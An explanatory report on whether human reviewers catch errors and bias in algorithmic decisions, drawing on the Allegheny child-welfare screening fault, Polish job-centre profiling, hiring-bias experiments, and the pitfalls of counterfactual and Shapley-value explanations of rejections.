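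The investigators' findings suggest that these were good decisions. When screeners investigated a case with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the county offered services to the family in more than half of the cases with an understated score, but in only 15% of the others. The evidence is incomplete because nobody knows what an investigator would have found in the families that the screeners turned away.

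The screeners did take the tool into account, so a wrong score could have affected their decisions. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after its introduction, but they changed which ones they chose. Among cases that the correct score would have labelled mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

When the displayed score was too high, however, screeners investigated about as often as they did in other cases with the same displayed score, except at the very top of the scale. Perhaps they thought an unnecessary visit was a smaller mistake than a missed case of abuse, though the families visited may disagree.

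### What the screeners could see

The fault affected the score but not the county's records, so a screener who looked up a family could still find the earlier reports that the software had counted as zero. She had also heard what the caller said. De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to this information was a key reason for the good results.

Unlike the screener, the Polish counsellor met the person face to face, but she had about five minutes and a list of fixed answers. Most of what she learned in the interview went straight into the score. If she misunderstood an answer, the software carried her mistake into the score, and she had no second source to check the answer against.

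The effort of disagreeing can't explain the difference by itself. Getting a supervisor's approval is at least as much trouble as typing a justification, yet the screeners still declined to investigate 34% of the cases labelled mandatory. Experience can't explain it either, because Polish job centre staff had also decided whom to help before the software arrived. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters*, a more recent analysis of the Polish scheme, that research has concentrated on the mental limits that make people rely too much on software and neglected their circumstances. She groups these circumstances under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. In Poland nearly all of them discouraged counsellors from disagreeing: the law tied benefits to the profile, the office was short of staff, and the software required reasons only from those who changed the result.

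A recruiter who opens the original CVs can check the software against them, as the screeners could with the county's records, but one who sees only the software's summary is in a position closer to the counsellor's.

The Allegheny study also has a limit that matters for hiring. It counts a score as wrong if it differs from what the model would have produced with the right inputs, so it doesn't test whether screeners could notice a flaw in the model itself, such as too much weight on a family's past use of public services. Unlike a missing record, a bad weight may not be visible in any individual file.

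The tool showed screeners no explanation of its scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues are unsure whether one would have helped. A list of the inputs might have led someone to discover the fault much earlier, but it might also have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to check the original records, and they would then have missed more cases.

### When overriding reduces errors

Whether human review reduces mistakes depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the share of the software's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. Errors that survive the review make up *e* × (1 − *c*) of all decisions, and new errors make up (1 − *e*) × *w*. The review reduces the total only if

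*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*.

In other words, more than half of her overrides have to be right.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that software decides 1,000 applications and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 of the 100 errors (30%) but also wrongly overrides 45 of the 900 correct decisions (5%). Errors rise from 100 to 115, or from 10% to 11.5% of all decisions, even though she is six times as likely to override a wrong decision as a correct one.

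To break even, she would have to be nine times as likely to change a wrong result as a correct one, because there are nine correct results for every wrong one. If the software were wrong only 2% of the time, she would have to be 49 times as likely. If it were wrong 30% of the time, the same reviewer would reduce the error rate to 24.5%. So as a tool improves, a reviewer of fixed ability eventually does more harm than good, unless she learns to leave more of its results alone.

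This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the 30 errors she fixed were wrongful rejections and the 45 she introduced were unnecessary interviews, the employer might consider that an improvement.

The formula suggests that Polish counsellors overrode profiles too rarely to do much good or harm. If 10% of the profiles were wrong and all the counsellors' changes were right, they would have corrected 5.8% of the errors.

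The formula is harder to apply to Allegheny, because a screener can be right to override a correct score. A score of 18 can be correct and an investigation still pointless, for example if the county has just completed one. If the right decision were always to follow a correctly calculated score, screeners would have overridden 43% of the false mandatory labels and 34% of all mandatory labels. More than half of their overrides would then have been right only if about 40% of the labels were false, and the real share was probably well below that, because most scores were accurate or nearly so. By this measure the screeners made things worse, but it unfairly counts justified overrides as mistakes.

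The same difficulty arises in hiring, where a correct score isn't always a correct decision and employers seldom learn how a rejected candidate would have performed. Experimenters can avoid this problem by building known errors into a tool, as some have done with hiring software.

### What experiments on people and AI have found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. They compared people working with an AI system against whichever did better alone, the people or the system. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). This is a fairly small loss, but the interval excludes zero.

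The average combines two opposite effects. Working together improved results when people were better than the AI on their own, but adding a person made results worse when the AI was better. Based on the override formula, the likely reason is that people who are good at a task can usually tell which outputs are wrong, while people who are worse at it than the software have less to go on when they disagree.

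These findings don't show that human review is worse than having no software, because a recruiter with a good tool may do less well than the tool alone and still do better than she would without it. The experiments also all predate the current generation of AI systems. If newer systems outperform people at more tasks, more uses will be of the kind in which Vaccaro and colleagues found losses. But participants in experiments usually have much the same information as the system, and the screeners in Allegheny did well largely because they had more than the system did.

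### Green's case against relying on the reviewer

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require human oversight of algorithms used by governments. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require of them. Green concludes that requiring a human to check the output makes a flawed algorithm look safe, so agencies adopt tools that they would otherwise have had to defend, and blame can fall on the official at the end of the process.

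The Polish case supports the central claim. Counsellors formally made the final decision on every profile but changed almost none, so anyone relying on them to catch mistakes would have had what Green calls "a false sense of security".

Green proposes to replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that any human review it relies on works. The public could then examine the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The Polish ministry did test its questionnaire in 2013, on nearly 6,000 people at 24 job centres. Under Green's proposal, it would also have had to find out whether counsellors with five minutes per person could recognise a wrong profile, and the result might have kept the scheme from starting.

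The Allegheny results are the best evidence against the claim that people can't oversee algorithms. The screeners were ordinary staff with heavy responsibilities, and they caught many errors that nobody had warned them about. Green could answer that the conditions were unusually good, and that his proposal would allow human review wherever an agency can show such results. That seems right, and it narrows the disagreement to who must prove whether human review works. At present, an agency can usually assume that its reviewers are effective until somebody shows otherwise.

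Timing is a more difficult problem for Green, because approval before adoption depends on tests of the tool as designed, and the fault in Allegheny arose when the software queried live databases. A public hearing in early 2016 would not have found it. The screeners limited the damage while the fault lasted, but apparently did not realise that their disagreements with the score had a common cause. If the county had regularly collected the cases in which they overruled the software and looked for a pattern, it might have found the missing records sooner.

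## Experiments on whether people correct a biased hiring tool

The fault in Allegheny was an accident, but two recent experiments gave people deliberately biased hiring tools. Their results differ sharply on how closely people follow a tool, but in both, the reviewers failed to remove the tool's bias. One explanation, from an older experiment, is that recruiters put in less effort when the tool is good.

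### Choosing between equally good candidates

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied 528 adults in the United States recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants were not professional recruiters. The largest group, 39%, said they had a small amount of experience hiring or managing employees.

Each participant screened candidates for four vacancies. Eight of the study's 16 occupations were well paid, such as construction manager, and eight were low paid, such as housekeeper. For each vacancy, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the five candidates were about equally qualified, according to 40 other people who had rated their work histories without seeing names. Two of these four were White, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on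 the participant's group. All were men, and their names and membership of student and community groups signalled their race.

The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified and served as an attention check. The researchers discarded the 15% of trials in which participants chose him, so the remaining data probably describe people who were more careful than average. An employer can't discard the decisions of inattentive reviewers. The researchers also dropped some trials because of an error in the early recommendations, which left 1,526 trials.

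Everyone who passed the check had picked three of the four good candidates, so they had to choose two from one racial group and one from the other. Wilson and colleagues measured how often two of the three were White.

Participants filled the first vacancy without help and the other three with a simulated AI. The neutral AI recommended one candidate from each group, while the severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. To make the moderately biased AI realistic, the researchers had three language models rank CVs and copied the rates at which the models favoured White candidates. For well-paid jobs, the models favoured White candidates over Black candidates about 84% of the time. Other participants saw the same degree of bias in the opposite direction.

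The table gives the estimated share of choices in which White candidates got two of the three interviews.

| AI recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias for non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Severe bias for non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

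Without AI or with a neutral AI, participants showed no clear racial preference. The gap between 41% and 54% for low-paid jobs was not statistically significant. With a moderately biased AI, participants favoured White candidates at almost the same rate as the AI. Their choices were noticeably less biased than the AI's only when its bias was severe, and even then they mostly followed it.

### What the 90% figure means

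The study is best known for finding that people followed a biased AI up to 90% of the time. That figure is for well-paid jobs when the AI was severely biased. It doesn't mean that people accept 90% of all recommendations, or that 90% of participants were biased.

It also overstates the gap between individual candidates. When White candidates got most of the interviews, both White candidates were chosen, but so was one of the two non-White candidates. A White candidate's chance of an interview was 0.904 × 1 + 0.096 × 0.5, or about 95%, and a non-White candidate's was 0.904 × 0.5 + 0.096 × 1, or about 55%. That gap of 40 percentage points is still very large for equally qualified candidates, who would each have had a 75% chance if participants had treated the groups equally.

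However, the participants had little reason to disagree with the AI. Because the candidates were equally good, following a recommendation didn't mean turning down anyone better. Participants also saw each level of bias only once. A fair tool that picked two of the four good candidates at random would choose the two White candidates one time in six, so nobody could tell from a single vacancy that the severely biased AI was unfair.

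The experiment therefore shows that people pass on a tool's bias when nothing in the CVs contradicts it, but not that they would reject a clearly better candidate on the tool's advice. The hotline screeners in Allegheny did well because the county's records often contradicted a wrong score. But an employer with thousands of applications will have many candidates who look about the same on paper, and a tool that is biased in choosing between them could affect a lot of them.

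### Professionals who hardly followed the tool

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who make such decisions at work. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment.

The applicants were 528 members of the public, coincidentally the same number as in the American study. The stand-in for job performance was how many short sums they could add up in five minutes. For loan repayment, it was how much they said they would give back if a banker lent them 100 points that grew to 300.

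The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The discriminatory version used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and a score for a short questionnaire, which the professionals saw as an "interview" score. It favoured men and Germans. The fair version left out gender and nationality. About a third of the professionals received advice from each version, and the rest had no AI.

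Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times and could earn more by choosing people who performed well. The researchers told them whether their AI discriminated. Those with the discriminatory version could also see a plus or minus sign next to an applicant's gender.

The professionals followed even the strongest recommendations only 55% of the time, and they followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one. People would reach 55% if they copied the AI in 10% of their choices and tossed a coin for the rest. To reach the 90% in the American study, they would have to copy it in about 81% of their choices.

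The EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission unit that ran the study, wrote that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice". It later emphasised that they were just as likely to follow an AI whether or not its designers had made it fair (EU Policy Lab, 2025). The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only the later one could easily think the overseers had obeyed the AI.

The advice did have some effect. Without AI, the professionals as a group tended to favour women and Germans. The discriminatory AI made them less likely to choose Italians, and among male professionals it turned a preference for women into a preference for men. With the fair AI, male professionals showed no apparent gender preference, but German professionals remained as biased against Italians as they were without AI.

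### What the professionals overrode, and why

Before choosing any applicants, the professionals said how much each characteristic mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. Only 17% said gender was irrelevant, and only 10% said nationality was. Those who stated a stronger preference for women or Italians chose them more often. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people override a fair AI to suit their own discriminatory preferences, and that fair-minded people don't stop an unfair AI from causing discrimination.

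The researchers also tested whether accurate advice could make a prejudiced person discriminate more effectively. Suppose a manager will hire a woman over a man only if she is at least two points better, and her true score is 7 while his is 6. If an AI tells the manager the exact scores, he will choose the man every time. Without the AI he has to guess, and he will sometimes think she is an 8 and the man a 5 and hire her, so better information would reduce her chances. The experiment found no consistent sign of this effect. People's preferences affected their choices about as much with the AI as without it.

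The researchers later interviewed 13 of the professionals, who generally put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. Some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One from the financial sector said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most didn't know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination by AI.

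The interviewees also thought they were better than software at judging individual cases, especially "soft" qualities such as how someone came across in an interview. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. These are the views of a few volunteers, and people may not know why they decide as they do. In the main experiment, professionals' reports of how much they relied on the AI were not significantly related to how often they followed it.

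The interviews suggest one reason authority to override a tool may not be enough. A reviewer may have the time and competence to notice that a tool favors men, and still accept its recommendation because she thinks that is what her company wants.

### Why the two experiments disagree

In the American study, people with more hiring experience were not noticeably better at resisting the biased recommendations.

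The tasks were also very different. The Americans had to compare five CVs in four minutes, and the good candidates were equally qualified by design. The Europeans saw six facts about each of two applicants, who often differed in education or interview score. The Europeans had also just stated their own preferences, which may have made them more inclined to act on those preferences. These differences gave the Europeans more reasons to form their own view, but comparing two such different experiments can't show which reason mattered most.

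Wilson and colleagues note that earlier studies also disagree about whether people amplify or reduce an AI's bias. Neither result should reassure an employer, because reviewers who copy a biased tool pass on its bias, and those who ignore a fair one may introduce their own. An employer that looked only at how often its reviewers override the tool would rate the Europeans as far more independent than the Americans and miss that the Europeans were discriminating too.

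### When a better tool makes recruiters try less

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a paper that predates today's language models, Dell'Acqua argues that people have less reason to check a tool as it becomes more accurate.

In his model, a recruiter can follow the AI at no cost, or she can investigate the candidate herself. Investigating always gives her the right answer but takes effort, which has a cost *C* of between 0 and ½. A correct decision is worth 1 to her. If the AI's signal leaves her believing that the candidate is good with probability *P*, she will investigate only when

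*C* < *P* < 1 − *C*.

Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to her and the effort of investigating takes away 0.2. If a mediocre AI leaves her 75% sure that a candidate is good, following it is worth 0.75 and investigating is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so she investigates and gets the right answer. If a better AI leaves her 85% sure, following it is worth 0.85, so she doesn't investigate and is wrong 15% of the time. The choice is reasonable from her point of view, but her employer gets worse decisions after buying a better tool. She would check everything if the AI were useless and would never need to check a perfect one, so in this model her accuracy is lowest somewhere in between.

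Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job. He asked them to judge applicants only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew how good each applicant was. He randomly gave the recruiters a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and told them which kind they had.

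Recruiters with higher-quality AI judged the applicants less accurately than those with lower-quality AI. Recruiters with lower-quality AI spent longer on each application, were less likely to accept the AI's recommendations automatically, and got better at working with it. These effects came mainly from the more experienced recruiters, who could improve on the lower-quality AI's advice. With higher-quality AI, experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones.

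The model depends heavily on the assumption that a recruiter who makes the effort is always right. Dell'Acqua presents this assumption as a simplification and argues that the same tension exists without it. But whether a recruiter's lack of effort does any harm depends on how accurate she is when she tries. If she is right only 80% of the time and can't tell when she is wrong, her employer is better off if she follows an AI that is right 85% of the time.

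Later research supports the idea only in part. The experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues confirm that a person and an AI together can do worse than the AI alone, but they don't show that lack of effort is the reason. In the European study, the discriminatory hiring AI was more accurate than the fair one (about 91% versus 85%), and the professionals followed both equally. That study wasn't designed to test whether accuracy affects effort, so it is only weak evidence against Dell'Acqua's idea.

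His finding is a good reason not to rely on recruiters to catch an accurate tool's rare mistakes, but it does little to justify buying a less accurate tool. The less accurate tool would make more mistakes about applicants, and the employer would be relying on tired reviewers to find them.

### How well recruiters do without AI

In the European study, human resources professionals without AI chose applicants who completed 59.1 sums on average, which was not significantly better than choosing at random. With either version of the AI, the applicants they chose averaged 59.9. If the professionals had followed every recommendation, their chosen applicants would have averaged 64.8 with the discriminatory AI and 61.2 with the fair one.

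This comparison is somewhat unfair to the professionals, because recruiters don't normally have to guess how fast someone can add from their age, income and education. The AI had also learned from the results of these same applicants, and Gaudeul and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate group to test it on, so it might do less well with new applicants. But the result agrees with the interview experiment by Avery and colleagues, in which the software's scores predicted applicants' later employment much better than the recruiters' scores did.

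An employer might also be reluctant to give up a discriminatory tool, because leaving out gender and nationality reduced the average from 64.8 sums to 61.2. Recruiters who are rewarded only for the performance of the people they hire have a reason to prefer the discriminatory version.

It is less clear whether people or software discriminate more. The Americans showed no clear racial preference until they saw biased recommendations, while the Europeans had preferences of their own. Gaudeul and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci in which AI helped to close a gender gap in hiring. The AI corrected evaluators' beliefs about women, and more women applied because they expected it to be fairer. A well-designed tool can therefore reduce discrimination, even if people can't be relied on to correct a biased one.

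### What is different for a working recruiter

Recruiters at work often don't have to look at the recommendations. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) examines gender bias on a real recruitment system where recruiters decide for each job whether to consult the AI's list, based partly on the job's industry and how hard it seems to fill. Those who consult the list can then add candidates from their own search.

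Recruiters using such a system could reduce the AI's bias, or add their own, when they reject people it recommended or find people it missed. The laboratory experiments test only how people choose from a fixed list. But field data are harder to interpret, because recruiters may use the AI mainly for difficult vacancies. If those jobs end up with fewer women on the shortlist, the cause could be the AI or the kind of job.

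The experiments also involved very little money. The Americans received $8.65 regardless of how well they chose. A European recruiter who followed the discriminatory AI every time would have gained about five more sums, worth roughly €0.84. A bad hire costs a real employer far more, which might make recruiters read more carefully but could also make them more afraid of being blamed for departing from the score.

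Being accountable to a manager could have mixed effects too. Gaudeul and colleagues cite research by Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh (2024), who found that people don't necessarily feel guilty about following a biased algorithm, which they attribute to people shifting responsibility to the authority that gives the advice. If so, a recruiter who knew she would have to defend each decision herself might be less willing to follow a biased tool. The interviews in Italy and Germany suggest that this would work only if her employer really wanted her to object.

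Repeated use should make severe bias easier to notice. Suppose a recruiter fills five vacancies, each with four equally good candidates, two White and two non-White, and the tool recommends only the two White ones every time. The chance of a fair tool doing this is 1 in 7,776. Moderate bias would be much harder to spot, because real applicants aren't matched on quality. If a tool recommends more men for an engineering job, the recruiter may not know whether it is biased or more qualified men applied.

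Feedback on past decisions might also help. Finance professionals in a workshop after the European experiment said they wanted to compare the AI's past recommendations with the outcomes. A bank can do this fairly easily for the loans it grants, but neither banks nor employers can do it for the people they turn away.

### Whether it helps to notice the bias

Some studies suggest that people rely less on a biased tool once they recognise the bias. In a 2024 study by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, cited by Wilson and colleagues, recommendations favoured either German or Turkish candidates, and participants relied on them less if they noticed the bias. According to Gaudeul and colleagues, a 2021 study by Jussupow and others found this effect only among evaluators who were aware of gender stereotypes in society.

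The European professionals are an exception. They followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one and rated it no less fair, even though the researchers had told them outright that it discriminated. Most of them had already said that gender and nationality mattered to their choice, so they may not have seen anything to correct.

The American study suggests that people recognise some kinds of bias more readily than others. Among participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, choices changed by only 4% on average when a severely biased AI matched common stereotypes, for example by recommending only White candidates for well-paid jobs. When the AI went against the stereotypes, their choices changed by 49.3%. This exploratory finding needs confirming, but if it is right, a recruiter alert to familiar prejudice could still miss a bias she doesn't expect.

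### Attempts to make reviewers fairer

Many employers use implicit association tests in training on unconscious bias. A test-taker sorts words and pictures into categories as quickly as she can, and the test compares her reaction times to estimate how closely she associates, say, White people with high status. In the American study, the test and the screening task together take only about half an hour, so Wilson and colleagues could have some participants take the test before the screening task and others after it.

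Those who took it first made less stereotypical choices. For well-paid jobs, their preference for Black candidates was 13% higher and for Hispanic candidates 12.7% higher. In the comparison between White and Asian candidates, the main change was a 12.6% fall in the preference for Asian candidates for low-paid jobs.

This result is promising but weak. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect on how participants treated the two kinds of job, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The effect was on stereotyping in general, so it doesn't show that the test made people better at resisting a biased AI. Participants' scores on the test also didn't predict their choices, which suggests that the test may have worked just by reminding them about stereotypes. They screened the candidates right after taking it, whereas an employee who takes the test at an annual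 training day may have forgotten about it by the time she next reviews applications.

The European study in effect tested two other measures. Telling reviewers that a tool discriminated made no measurable difference to how often they followed it. Removing gender and nationality from the tool's inputs worked better because it stopped the tool from pushing choices towards men and Germans, but reviewers could still act on their own preferences.

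Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend guidance on when to override, feedback to reviewers about their own performance and biases, and regular checks on their overrides. They didn't test these recommendations. Feedback could backfire if it covered only how well the chosen applicants performed, because the discriminatory AI did better on that measure.

They also want employers to check both the software's recommendations and the final decisions for discrimination. A bias audit of the fair AI alone would have shown that it ignored nationality, and the employer might have concluded that Italian applicants were being treated fairly. Only an audit of the people chosen would have shown that the German professionals using the AI were still less likely to pick Italians.

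## How a rejection is explained, and whether the explanation is true

Software can produce explanations for reviewers and rejected applicants, but the explanations are not always true or useful. They are easiest to test on a tool simple enough to check by hand.

Suppose an employer scores applicants with this formula:

score = 0.4 × years of experience + 1.5 × certificate − 0.8 × years out of work.

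"Certificate" is 1 for applicants who hold a certain trade certificate and 0 for everyone else. One applicant has four years of experience, no certificate and one year out of work. Her score is 1.6 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.8, which is below the pass mark of 2.0, so the tool rejects her.

### Two ways to have passed

With the certificate, she would have scored 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3. With three more years of experience, she would have scored exactly 2.0. Both statements are correct counterfactual explanations. Removing her year out of work would not have been enough by itself, because it would have raised her score only to 1.6.

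Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations give people counterfactual explanations of every automated decision, including favourable ones and those in which a human took part. Wachter and Mittelstadt had argued earlier that the GDPR contains no right to have a specific decision explained. The three thought counterfactuals could help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without describing the inside of the model. Even a small neural network in one of their examples had 941 weights.

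To find a counterfactual, a computer looks for an altered application *x′* that solves

min over *x′*, max over *λ*: *λ* × (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*).

Here *x* is the real application, *f*(*x′*) is the tool's output for the altered one, and *y′* is the output the applicant wanted. If a pass counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, then *y′* = 1. The first term penalises altered applications that miss this target, and the computer raises *λ* until it finds one that comes close enough. The second term, *d*, is the distance between the two applications, so the search favours small changes.

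Years and certificates have no common unit, so somebody has to decide what counts as small. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input *k* by how much that input usually varies, and adding up the results:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σ |*xₖ* − *x′ₖ*| / MAD*ₖ*.

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance between people's values and the middle value. If half of the applicants hold the certificate, its MAD is 0.5, so gaining it counts as a change of 1 / 0.5 = 2. If the MAD of experience is one year, three more years count as a change of 3, and the certificate is the closer counterfactual. But if the MAD of experience is three years, the same three years count as a change of only 1, and the employer would tell her about experience instead. The two cases differ only in the other applicants. If 60% of applicants held the certificate, its MAD would be zero, and the designer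 would have to choose another figure to avoid dividing by zero.

Wachter and colleagues tried several measures of distance on a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The simplest measure produced nonsense, such as a grade average of 8.4 and a race of 0.3, where 0 stood for White and 1 for Black. The measure based on the median absolute deviation (MAD) gave readable answers. For one Black student with an exam score of 28, the network would have predicted an average grade if the student had scored 33.5 and been White.

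That counterfactual showed that the network used race. But Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. Suppose the employer's tool also secretly added 1.2 points for men. A man with our applicant's record would score 2.0 and pass. She would still have passed with the certificate, and she would have no reason to suspect discrimination.

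A single counterfactual also describes only one way to pass. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary reasons from sufficient ones and finds that nearly all existing methods produce a type of sufficient reason. For our applicant, the certificate would have been sufficient but not necessary, because more experience would also have been enough.

### Dividing the score among the inputs

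Feature attribution instead measures how much each input contributed to the score. For a formula like this one, an input's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average in a comparison group. The table shows these contributions for two comparison groups, using invented averages.

| Input | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Contribution | Average of those hired | Contribution |
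|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | 4 | 5 | −0.40 | 8 | −1.60 |
| Certificate | 0 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.6 | −0.90 |
| Years out of work | 1 | 0.5 | −0.40 | 0.4 | −0.48 |
| Total | | | −1.55 | | −2.98 |

The rejected applicant lost the most points for having no certificate when compared with all applicants, but for her experience when compared with the people the employer hired. Both calculations are correct and use the same formula and the same application. An employer that sends her only the "principal reason" for her rejection has therefore chosen that reason, perhaps without realising it, by choosing the comparison group.

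These contributions are Shapley values, which come from a method in game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here, the inputs are the players and the score is the payoff. The method starts with an average application and replaces its entries with the applicant's own, one at a time. The change in score from each replacement can depend on which entries were replaced earlier, so the method averages that change over every possible order.

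In our example the order doesn't matter. Replacing five years of experience with four always lowers the score by 0.4, whatever the other entries are. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, give the general result for a linear model whose inputs are statistically independent:

*φⱼ* = *βⱼ* × (*xⱼ* − E[*xⱼ*]),

where *φⱼ* is the contribution of input *j*, *βⱼ* is its weight, *xⱼ* is the applicant's value and E[*xⱼ*] is the average.

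The method is popular partly because the contributions always add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the average applicant's. Here the average applicant scores 2.35, our applicant scores 0.8, and the contributions total −1.55. The Shapley value is the only method with this property that also gives zero to inputs that never affect the score, gives equal amounts to inputs that always contribute equally, and, when a score is the sum of two simpler scores, gives each input the sum of its contributions to those two scores.

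None of these properties determines which comparison group the employer should use. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) argues that the person asking for the explanation should choose that group deliberately, because people usually want to know why one thing happened and not another. For example, "Why did I score lower than the people you hired?" is a different question from "Why did I score lower than a typical applicant?"

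Merrick and Taly, who worked at Fiddler Labs, a company that sells software for explaining models, tested how the choice of comparison group changes the explanation of a rejection. They used a model of loan defaults that had rejected a borrower with a high income. When they compared the borrower with all applicants, income, credit score and debts relative to income seemed to have had no effect, but all three counted against the borrower when the comparison was with accepted applicants. The number of recently opened accounts was the principal reason in both comparisons, so changing the group doesn't always change it.

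American lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Official guidance suggests identifying these reasons by comparing the applicant either with all applicants or with those who scored at or just above the pass mark, according to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019). Barocas and colleagues add that it is unclear whether lenders use these methods.

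The second option could give our applicant another answer. Suppose the people who only just passed averaged four years of experience and 0.6 years out of work, and 60% held the certificate. Their average score would be 2.02. Her experience would contribute 0.4 × (4 − 4) = 0, so it would no longer be listed as a reason, even though it was the main one when the employer compared her with the people it hired.

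### When the methods disagree

Real tools often have many more than three inputs. An exact Shapley calculation must consider every combination of inputs, which is 8 for three inputs but more than a billion for 30. Aas and colleagues put the practical limit at around ten inputs. Beyond that, programs such as Kernel SHAP estimate the contributions from a sample of combinations. Kernel SHAP also assumes that the inputs are independent, which is very rarely true in practice. Aas and colleagues warn that its explanations can be very wrong when the inputs are dependent, even for a linear model.

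Methods that take these relationships into account can mislead too. Merrick and Taly describe an imaginary removal company that hires every man who applies and no women. Ninety per cent of the applicants are men, and all the good lifters are men. When the company hires a man who lifts well, the original version of SHAP gives his sex and his lifting equal credit, 0.05 each. The company's rule ignores lifting, but lifting gets credit because any applicant who lifts well must be a man and will therefore be hired. Kernel SHAP and another Shapley method both give his sex all the credit, but the amount is 0.10 with Kernel SHAP and 0.50 with the other. An auditor who saw only the original SHAP result might conclude that the company gave strength as much weight as sex.

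All these methods use Shapley values. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) explains that the uniqueness claimed for these values applies only to the formula for dividing the payoff. Researchers still have to decide what it means for an input to be absent, and they have done so in different ways.

An average can also make an important input look irrelevant. Suppose an applicant has five years of experience, and half of her comparison group has one year while the other half has nine. Her experience adds 1.6 points compared with the first half and subtracts 1.6 compared with the second, so its average contribution is zero. Merrick and Taly found this in a model that predicted bicycle rentals. The hour of the day seemed to have almost no effect on average, but it was the largest factor in over 60% of the individual comparisons.

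In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of participants said they ran into disagreements like these in their everyday work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) notes that practitioners then have little concrete evidence about which explanation to trust, if any. It proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

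### Explanations that hide discrimination

A dishonest developer could also produce misleading explanations on purpose. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built discriminatory models, then disguised them. Two decided purely by race, using data on criminal defendants in Florida and on crime in American communities. A third decided which German loan applicants were good customers purely by gender.

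They then explained the decisions with SHAP and with LIME, another popular method, which fits a simple model to the tool's behaviour around one person's case. The explanations presented harmless factors as the important ones. According to Slack and colleagues, neither method flagged race or gender as important in any of the test cases.

This shows that a developer could disguise a biased tool, but not that sellers of hiring software have done so. Later papers, including *SHLIME* (2025), propose defences. A regulator has a simpler option, which is to audit the tool's decisions for bias, because the disguise changes only the explanations. If a tool passes only men, the audit will reveal it.

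### Advice that doesn't work

An explanation can be correct and still be bad advice. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a lender that considers both income and length of employment. If it tells a rejected applicant to earn more, he may move to a better-paid job, which resets his length of employment. The lender may then reject him again for a reason it never mentioned.

The same thing could happen to our applicant. Suppose the certificate takes a year of full-time study. She would have the certificate but would have been out of work for two years, so she would score 1.6 + 1.5 − 1.6 = 1.5, still below the pass mark. The advice works only if getting the certificate keeps her out of work for less than about four and a half more months. If she studied in the evenings while working for a year, she would score 2.7. The employer's statement that she would have passed with the certificate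 was true, but it assumed that everything else stayed the same.

The same assumption hides how much her year out of work lowered her score. The gap took off 0.8 points directly, and the year of experience she missed would have added another 0.4. If she had worked through that year, she would have had five years of experience and no gap, and would have passed with a score of exactly 2.0. Yet the year out isn't the principal reason in any of the three comparisons, and it doesn't appear in either of the one-change counterfactuals. If she had taken the year to care for a baby, she might have grounds for a discrimination complaint, but the employer's explanation would give her little reason to think so.

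Barocas and colleagues identify several other assumptions that can fail:

- **More may not always be better.** A model might favour people who have spent two to four years in their job over those who have spent five or more. Someone told to stay longer could overshoot.
- **The model may change.** Lenders regularly retrain their models, so advice can be out of date by the time a person has followed it. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and her co-authors think the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. A lender could keep such a promise, but an employer may have filled the job. It could at most promise an interview for the next vacancy.
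- **The advice may conflict with the rest of a person's life.** Somebody who needs a new job for its health insurance won't stay in the old one just to improve a credit application.

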